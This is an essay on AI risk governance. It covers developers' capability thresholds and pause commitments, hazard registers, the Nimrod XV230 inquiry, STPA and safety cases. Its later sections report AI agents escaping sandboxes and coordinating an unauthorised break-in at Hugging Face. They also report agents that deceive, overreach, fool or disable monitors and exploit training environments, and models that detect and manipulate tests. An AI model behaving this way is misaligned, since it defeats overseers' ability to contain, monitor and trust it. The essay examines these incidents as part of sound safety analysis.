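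These arrangements resemble the military practice of sending serious risks up the hierarchy, but they work less well in AI companies. The head of the company is responsible for beating its competitors, so escalating a decision doesn't remove the pressure to release.

The frameworks also depend on staff who can do the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

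### The first model in OpenAI's top class

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" class in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The class got its first real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached it. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules.

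In further tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation and used them in its attack. In another, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. Based on these results, OpenAI designated the model "Critical" on 1 September and released it two days later, with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities. The whole process took 27 days.

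OpenAI's handling of Astra is good evidence that a capability threshold can change what a developer does. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, encrypted saved copies of the model and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the extra monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

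However, the threshold doesn't explain all of OpenAI's response. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and the models responsible can't have been in the "Critical" class, since Astra was the first to enter it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the escaped model was running without the relevant monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that bases its safeguards on estimated ability will be least protected against the models it underestimates.

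The episode also shows how loosely "halt" can be interpreted. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the responses to "Critical" models were still unspecified, and OpenAI had not specified them when Astra arrived. It then set out requirements in a series of announcements, stopped the work that did not meet them and continued the rest.

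The text of OpenAI's promise doesn't settle whether the company kept it, because it doesn't define which work counts as development or who decides that the new safeguards are good enough for development to restart. OpenAI arguably kept the promise by specifying safeguards almost as soon as it suspected that Astra was "Critical". But the promise was arguably supposed to prevent OpenAI from writing a standard after the model existed. OpenAI promised a revised framework in August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described structured safety arguments for training runs as an aspiration.

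The condition for leaving the class is equally vague. OpenAI may release a "Critical" model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. OpenAI has filters and monitors in addition to the model's own refusals. But nothing in the framework shows whether a refusal rate of 80% would have been enough or 99% should have been required.

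### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment was stronger than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. But it had an exception, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it replaced that commitment with a list of what the company plans to do on its own and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following by itself.

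Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The world may then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's recommendations and its own plan differ widely in places. For models that could help to create novel biological weapons, it recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which should withstand even well-resourced attackers. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models. Readers of the old policy would have expected the company to stop until its security was adequate, unless a competitor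 had already gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, it may go ahead with less security than it recommends.

One can defend this as honest, because a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little and may lead regulators to think the problem is under control. The new policy also adds duties that Anthropic can meet by itself. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them.

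Critics think Anthropic abandoned its most important commitment when it dropped the unilateral pause. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited this decision. They also objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

The critics have the better argument about the purpose of a commitment. A promise to pause matters only when a company has a reason not to pause, and the most likely reason is that it would fall behind competitors. An exception for that case removes most of the promise's value. The 2025 policy's exception already weakened the promise, and the new policy weakens it further. Anthropic may still be right that pausing while competitors continue would do more harm than good, but it has a great deal to gain from reaching that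 conclusion.

Anthropic has kept a conditional version, under which it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. If two companies each make this promise but can't inspect each other, neither will have the confidence it needs, so neither has to change anything, even though both would prefer that both be careful. The promise would become useful if someone could check whether developers were following the recommendations. Anthropic accepts this, and thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers need to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

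### Coloured lines and European tiers

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tie their classes more directly to actions. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first published in July 2025, has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk they consider intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both.

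The yellow zone serves roughly the same purpose as OpenAI's "High" class. The top classes differ because OpenAI can release a model in its top class once the safeguards are good enough, as happened with Astra, while a red line is supposed to mark a risk that nobody should take. Under the Chinese framework, assessors are supposed to consider where people will use the model and who might cause the harm, as well as the model's abilities. That addresses two of the gaps in sorting by capability alone. But a developer still has to place its own model in a zone, and a red line doesn't by itself give anyone else the power to enforce it.

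A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models by signing the Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, normally by defining tiers of risk for each hazard. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and can also take account of the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

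OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers for most hazards. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the second and third tiers closely match the "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and what could make them out of date.

Astra meets the description of the third cyber tier, the highest OpenAI listed. To satisfy the Code, OpenAI needs a further tier that Astra hasn't reached. Adding one would also be useful in practice, because without it a model much better at hacking than Astra would fall in the same tier and trigger no new response.

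The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The regulatory document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its financial limit is at least a hundred times lower, but the same model capability triggers safeguards against biological weapons in both documents. This suggests that OpenAI didn't calculate the threshold from an amount of harm, and the definition of harm has little effect on when the company must act. The threshold may still be appropriate, since help that lets a novice kill 50 people might also let them kill thousands.

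The Code covers harmful manipulation, such as using models to interfere in elections. OpenAI had dropped this hazard from its *Preparedness Framework* because it didn't fit the criteria, but now has to address it. OpenAI's approach is still exploratory, and it thinks monitoring after release will probably work better than testing beforehand. That may be correct, because manipulation depends heavily on how people spread the output, but relying on monitoring also means that no particular test result would stop a release.

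### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which were divided into four equally weighted groups. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

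| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best score on every criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

OpenAI came a close second overall with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere was last with 8%. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal using existing practices. The 28% in that column looks too low, because OpenAI reached 28% alone and other companies scored much higher on some of the criteria. For instance, G42 scored 90% for describing the security its models need, while OpenAI scored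 10%. The true combined score must be higher, which would also raise the overall 51%.

Companies scored lowest where the reasoning from abilities to safeguards is weak. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model. None showed convincingly that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. Hardly any company had a process for finding hazards that weren't already on its list.

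The companies' promises to stop were also weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, and the other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less. Meta, for example, promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible.

The scores measure written frameworks, and a company could be more or less careful than its framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests despite having promised to share results. A company also gets credit under the criteria for having a threshold, even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, so that result needs some caution. The assessment used Anthropic's 2025 policy. The 2026 version would probably lose points for its weaker promise to pause and might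 gain some for its Risk Reports.

A low score is partly excusable because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues present it as an aspiration. A developer could also reply that precise promises about unfamiliar systems would often turn out to be wrong. That is a fair reason to revise a threshold when the evidence changes, but it doesn't explain why so few companies name the person who can stop a release, since doing so requires no new science.

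The law may discourage precise promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to write "may" instead of "will". A legal minimum for what frameworks must promise would reduce that incentive to be vague.

### What a "low" rating commits a developer to

Anthropic's new policy relies less on fixed classes and more on written judgements about the overall level of risk. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security, the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". On the American military scale, a "low" rating means that a programme manager may accept the risk, whereas Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't attach an action to "low" or to any rating above it.

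The rating comes with some obligations. For AI systems that could sabotage important work, Anthropic has promised to publish what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how large it thinks the risk is. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. That caveat matters for Mythos 5.2, whose outputs expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models.

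Outsiders can criticise the reasoning once it is public, which is an advantage over publishing only a grade. But they can't tell how much risk "low" covers. Suppose it means a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contributes decisively to a disaster that kills 500 million people. The expected number of deaths is then 500,000, which few people would call low. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected number is 0.5. Anthropic could call either risk "low", and could move from one towards the other over several models without changing the rating.

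Readers also can't tell from the word what would have happened if the result had been worse. A "moderate" rating might have delayed the release, led to tighter monitoring or only produced a longer report. Under the current policy, Anthropic could also have decided that the benefits justified a higher risk.

Anthropic could make the rating more useful by publishing the conditions under which it would withdraw the rating. For example, it could promise to review the rating if monitors caught the model using passwords without permission more than a set number of times in a month, and to suspend the model's access to sensitive systems until the review was over. OpenAI's regulatory framework already requires staff to record conditions that would undermine their case for accepting a risk. Setting such conditions doesn't require knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but someone has to keep track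 of them after the release.

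## Hazard registers and how they fail

After a release, developers usually track hazards in a hazard register, a maintained list of a system's hazards with their scores, safeguards, owners and status. Defence engineers call it a hazard log.

Westergård (2025), in *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, lists the usual fields of a company's risk register: an identifier, a description, a ranking, an owner, actions and dates. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a guide for British military projects, asks for more, because people may need to find out years later why somebody accepted a risk. In that style, an entry for insecure code might look like this:

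| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference | H12 |
| Hazard | The model continues buggy code with more bugs |
| Accident it could cause | An intruder uses a flaw to read customers' data |
| Related hazards | H15: programmers trust the model's suggestions too much |
| Rating | 2B before safeguards, 2C after |
| Safeguard in place | Code scanner (owner: product engineers) |
| Safeguard planned | Training to block malicious suggestions (owner: training team) |
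| Status | Open |
| Evidence | Results of scanner tests |
| Journal | Who changed the entry, when and why |

The Ministry wants registers to separate existing safeguards from planned ones. The 2C rating in this example is premature because it counts training that hasn't happened yet.

A project team opens the register at the start of a project, before the design is final. One administrator edits it, and everyone else, including auditors, can only read it. An entry stays open until someone confirms that every safeguard is in place. The team revisits the register at regular intervals. It also does so when a change to the design, procedures or surroundings creates a hazard, when a relevant incident happens (even in testing), or when new information arrives. Each safeguard has its own owner. For example, a contractor might own a design change, while a training school owns a new lesson for mechanics.

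The Ministry doesn't let anyone delete an entry. Instead, the administrator closes it, marks it as "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and records the justification. Westergård thinks a register should leave out risks with a low likelihood and impact because they distract people from the important ones. The Ministry's rule is better for AI, because a hazard may be acceptable only until the next model comes out. A team can hide closed entries from the daily view without losing them.

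### A hazard log for AI systems

Many AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe what a system can do and how the developer tested it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a hazard log to these cards. The log would list potential harms found before release, the probability of each and the safeguards against it. The card would also record which hazards the developer had fixed in each version. Every hazard would get an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, modelled on the identifiers security specialists use for software flaws.

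In their invented example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the hazard a number, the engineers adjust a filter and the chatbot's instructions, and the company publishes a new version of the card describing the change. A hospital that uses the chatbot can then check whether its own version includes the fix.

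Because software can read the card, a company can also set up automatic "release gates" that block a release if, for example, a hazard has no recorded mitigation status or the filter is older than the previous one. Automation is also meant to reduce the work of keeping the card up to date. A program can fill in version numbers and test results, but it can't reliably decide whether a newly reported hazard is credible.

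The proposed log does not record severity. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue that a hazard's impact depends on where people use the system. Leaving severity out is reasonable for a supplier who doesn't know its customers, but each customer then has to add it before an entry can have a response class.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also define a safety hazard too narrowly. Their definition covers only unexpected behaviour outside the system's intended scope, so, like the Siemens definition, it leaves out a system that does harm by working as designed. They admit that having each developer number its own hazards until a central body exists could cause confusion and overlapping identifiers. They have published sample code but no trial of the log in a real product.

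### Unfinished entries and the loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

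The hazard records in the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe enough to fly, already had an entry for this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third.

The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that this work had gone badly wrong. According to its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both open and unclassified. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work.

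At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much was unfinished. The Ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, a defence company that was supposed to give independent advice, signed it off without reading any of them.

Nobody has to act on an unclassified hazard, so in practice it gets the same treatment as one in the lowest class. A simple remedy is to treat every hazard as top class until someone has rated it. The register could also show the number of open and unclassified hazards on its first page, where they would be harder to overlook.

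The Ministry's current guide goes some way towards this. Under the guide, equipment shouldn't enter service or potentially dangerous trials until someone has formally declared its risks as low as reasonably practicable, though it allows exceptions. AI developers could enforce a similar rule with a release gate. But a strict default gives people a reason to rate hazards hastily or leave doubtful ones off the register.

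### Scores set by people who want approval

After the handover, the Ministry's project team rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded that it plainly wasn't tolerable. A release gate that checked only for empty fields would have let the aircraft through, because the entry now had a rating.

Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But the design that caught fire had flown for only about 17 years, because the manufacturer had added part of the hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Even if the fleet had had no such fire in those 17 years, the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure would give an upper limit on the fire rate of 3/17 a year, or about one fire every six years.

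There had also been warnings. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes how fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal. In 2004 a duct of the same type ruptured in another Nimrod, and the inquiry concluded that this should have been treated as a warning.

The people who rated the hazards had reasons to want a reassuring answer. The Ministry's support organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and finding a serious fire risk would have required expensive changes to an old aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) complains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that safety cases in general tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they rate models they hope to sell.

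The Nimrod had an independent reviewer, so appointing one is not enough. The reviewer needs to examine the evidence and not only approve the process. One way to ensure this is to have the reviewer rate some hazards without seeing the team's ratings. If a team has underrated 10% of its hazards, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. But if only one hazard in a register of 100 is underrated, a sample of 20 has just a 20% chance of including it. The reviewer should therefore check every hazard that could be catastrophic and sample the rest.

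People who work with the system can also catch bad ratings. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recommended giving such people a major role. For a chatbot, these people would include the staff who read users' complaints.

### Scores that go out of date

A rating that was right when it was written can also be wrong two years later. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues gave a rating of 1E, catastrophic but improbable, to the hazard that Codex would help someone build an aerospace or weapons system. They proposed limiting how many requests users could make and restricting the model's ability to write helper functions (small pieces of code that other parts of a program use). With these safeguards, the rating became 3E, less severe but still improbable.

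The safeguards made no difference to the response, because both ratings mean "acceptable with management review". They could matter later if a better model raised the likelihood to "occasional", because a hazard with severity 1 would then require stopping operations, while one with severity 3 would only go to upper management.

Limiting the number of requests might make it harder to build a missile, but a finished missile would kill just as many people, so it is hard to see why the severity should fall. Khlaaf and colleagues may have lowered it because the likelihood was already in the lowest grade. A team that later updated only the likelihood would underestimate the risk.

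To check the safeguards, Khlaaf and colleagues proposed evaluating the model's capabilities continuously. But the entry doesn't specify which test result should lead to a new rating. They could have derived one from their own tests, which explain why they thought the harm improbable:

| Codex's limitation in 2022 | What should reopen the entry |
|---|---|
| It struggled with four or more interdependent variables | A model solves most unfamiliar problems of this kind |
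| It could write one function or module but not design a larger system | A model turns general requirements into a working program with several modules |
| It couldn't write correct code for processes that run at the same time | A model's code for such processes passes an expert's tests |
| It had learned mainly Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby | The developer trains a model on languages that engineers use more often for such systems, such as C++ |

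A company should also reopen the entry when it removes a safeguard. A coding assistant that can't write helper functions is much less useful, so a company has a commercial reason to drop that restriction. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, so the original reason for rating the hazard "improbable" no longer held. It is unclear whether OpenAI went back to the entry.

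Capability thresholds serve a similar purpose for a few hazards, since the developer has to reassess the hazard when a model crosses one. But help with aerospace software isn't one of the three areas that OpenAI's framework tracks, so that hazard would still need its own trigger for review.

An AI agent's rating can go out of date within a single task. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Alabi thinks that each time a long-running agent gains a new capability, someone should reassess what it can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. People couldn't reassess every agent at every step, but software could pause an agent when it obtains a password or reaches a new network, and ask a person to decide.

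### Harms that arise between entries

Registers encourage people to consider hazards one at a time, but many accidents happen only when two or more things go wrong. The Codex analysis lists insecure code and programmers' excessive trust in the model, which Khlaaf and colleagues call "falling asleep at the wheel", as separate hazards. They are worse together, because a programmer who trusts the model won't look for its mistakes.

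A register can include interactions that someone has already thought of. Khlaaf gives a sample entry in which a calculation error in a self-driving car produces a value that isn't a number. The error spreads to the speed limit in the car's planning software, and the car accelerates out of control. The Ministry of Defence also wants registers to link each hazard to all the accidents it could cause. But listing every possible interaction becomes impossible as a system grows, since ten components form 45 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400.

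Khlaaf therefore recommends supplementing hazard analysis with methods such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems. Instead of asking which part might fail, analysts ask how the people and machines that control a system could let it become dangerous. The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
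2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands they can give and what feedback they receive.
3. Work out when each command, or the lack of it, would be dangerous.
4. Find out what could cause this, such as missing feedback or a wrong belief about what the system is doing.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For a company that tests the hacking skills of AI agents, they might write:

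| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Staff learn that an agent has reached the internet but don't stop the test |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | Staff open a network connection that lets agents reach other companies' computers |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff start the agents before they turn on the monitoring |
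| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff pause the agents but restart them before anyone has fixed the gap |

The fourth step turns these examples into requirements. If staff might fail to stop a test because the person who receives the alert lacks the authority, the company should give that person the authority to stop it. If a monitor might miss a coordinated attack because it checks each agent separately, the company needs one that compares agents.

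STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so a team still needs another way to reach a rating such as 2B. It also depends on the diagram, and analysts can easily leave out a connection that nobody was supposed to make. Khlaaf recommends the method without showing that it finds hazards in AI systems that other methods miss.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in is a good test of how much registers miss, because many agents acted together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in a separate sandbox (a closed-off environment for testing).

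Suppose a register had contained the entry "an agent escapes from its sandbox", with a chance of 0.1% per agent. If the 1,200 agents worked alone, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 70%, and an average of 1.2 would escape. If the first to escape could tell all the others how, the chance of any escape would still be about 70%, but the average number of escapes would rise to about 840. The entry would be correct for each agent working alone, but it would badly understate the risk from the group.

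It is unknown whether OpenAI's hazard lists included agents working together to attack another company. But some of the danger was publicly known before the attack. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. It also found that people or agents could disable or fool some of the monitoring systems. An analyst who had read this report could have listed the possibility that an agent would break out of a test to get a better result.

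OpenAI also had more specific warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May. Neither this nor an alert in June stopped the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

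The break-in is therefore better evidence of a slow response than of an incomplete list. Under the Ministry of Defence's rules, the escape in May would have counted as an incident in testing, so someone would have had to update the register. That might not have helped if the update only added a line. A better rule would be to pause the activity after a relevant incident until someone has rated the hazard again and a person outside the project has agreed to continue.

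The Next Web also reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. A register that separated training from testing could easily omit this connection, because the training team would have had no entry about sandboxes and the testing team might not have known what the training rewarded. STPA could reveal it if the diagram included training among the things that control an agent's behaviour.

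### Systems with no fixed use

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the ways it will be used, so it can't know when its hazard register is complete. By contrast, a team that assesses an infusion pump knows that nurses will use it to give drugs.

Khlaaf's remedy, the operational design domain, comes from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. A car might be unsafe in a city or a snowstorm but safe on a motorway in clear weather, so its developer assesses it for those conditions and doesn't let it drive itself in any others. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose.

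For AI, Khlaaf proposes describing the domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health or finance;
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system processes and workers who label data;
- the part of the system where a problem could start, such as the training data or the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age or race;
- the assets at stake, such as data or money.

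Assessors go through combinations of these headings and ask what could go wrong in each. This can reveal hazards that a list based only on a product's users would miss. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a worker who labels hateful material for training suffers lasting psychological harm, although no customer sees the material.

The task is much smaller when the assessor considers only one application. Khlaaf lists 17 applications, 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of assets, which give 18,088 combinations even without the parts of the system. One application has 1,064 combinations, most of which an assessor can dismiss quickly.

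Khlaaf concludes that using a general-purpose model in several fields requires a separate assessment for each use. A developer could hardly do this alone. If it had 10,000 business customers and spent two days on each, the work would take one person about 90 years. The customers are better placed to do it. A bank, for example, knows how it will use a model and who would be hurt by a mistake.

The bigger difficulty is enforcing the boundary. A car can detect snow and disable self-driving, but a general-purpose chatbot has to infer from a few sentences whether someone is writing a novel or planning a crime. People who misuse a model also ignore its intended domain. Khlaaf's approach therefore works well for a product with a narrow purpose, such as software that reads X-rays. For a model that anyone can use for anything, it is more an argument for restricting the product than a way to complete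 the register.

A practical compromise is to divide the hazards between two registers. The developer's register would cover hazards that come with the model in any use, such as its ability to help with cyberattacks, and each customer's would cover those that depend on its own application. Under a Ministry of Defence rule, a team that finds a hazard that is another project's responsibility passes on the information and records that it has done so. An AI developer could do the same with customers, for example by telling a hospital that a new version of the model makes more mistakes about drug doses.

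### Paperwork and its uses

Even a complete and accurate register is useless if nobody consults it. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general for being too long, giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sitting on shelves once consultants had finished them. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process rather than whether the conclusions were right.

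AI companies could easily repeat these mistakes, especially if software fills in most of the fields. One test is to count how many entries have changed a decision in the past year, by delaying a release, changing a design or paying for a safeguard. If none has, the register is probably serving no purpose, although a very safe product could also go a year without needing such changes.

There is little direct evidence that AI hazard registers prevent accidents. Westergård tested an AI assistant that helped a company improve its general risk register. It suggested merging duplicate entries, making the descriptions consistent and adding new risks, and people surveyed thought the register had become more accurate and comprehensive. But the assistant sometimes invented things, and the study didn't measure whether the company made better decisions. The company, Inclus, specialises in risk management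 and was a partner in the research, so its experience may not be typical.

Clinical software would be a better place to look for evidence, because England's health service has long required suppliers to keep hazard logs for it. Researchers could compare those logs with later incident reports to find out how many of the reported harms had been logged, how suppliers had rated them and whether the planned safeguards existed. They should analyse software that uses AI separately, because its hazards may be harder to predict.

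The best defence of registers is that they let people find out who decided what. Because the records existed, the inquiry could show that BAE Systems had left H73 unfinished and that the Ministry's team had then called it tolerable. Without them, the people responsible could have said that nobody had thought of the danger. The Ministry warns its staff that courts may refer to a hazard log. This gives staff a reason to keep the log accurate, but it may also make them more cautious about what they write down.

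Named owners also help before an accident. If an entry names the engineer who will add a filter and the date it is due, a manager can ask that engineer about any delay.

### What safety cases add

A register lists hazards and safeguards, whereas a safety case has to explain why the safeguards are enough. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced AI system. Its main claim, that the system won't lead to a catastrophe, depends on claims about particular dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Each of these depends on further claims about what the developer does during development, at release and afterwards, and the lowest claims refer to evidence such as test results.

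This structure can fix several weaknesses of a register. The developer has to state its assumptions, such as the limit on Codex's abilities behind a claim that Codex can't help to build a missile. When a new model exceeds that limit, readers can see which conclusions no longer follow. Because the main claim is about the whole system, the developer also has to consider how hazards interact and whether many small accepted risks add up to a large one.

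A safety case only has these advantages if people keep it up to date. Feakins and colleagues complain that existing work on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on the moment of release, when a developer argues that tests haven't found anything dangerous. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe mainly because of decisions made throughout the design, and for which crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. The comparison is fair, but engine designers know much more about why their designs work than AI developers do. An AI developer may have to rely more on tests because it has less other evidence.

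Safety cases don't fix the other failures. The Nimrod had one, but it was incomplete and biased. The safety researcher Tim Kelly has also warned about safety cases in which the developer only claims to have dealt with every identified hazard and refers the reader to the register. Any hazard missing from the register is then missing from the safety case too.

Some critics think that arguing for a system's safety encourages people to look for reassurance. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence, but they reply that developers making a good safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

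A new name would probably have changed little. Kelly gives more useful advice, which is that one person should build the argument and another should have the skills to attack it. Organisations often leave the second role unfilled. An AI developer could give a second team the same register and ask it to write the strongest case against releasing the model.
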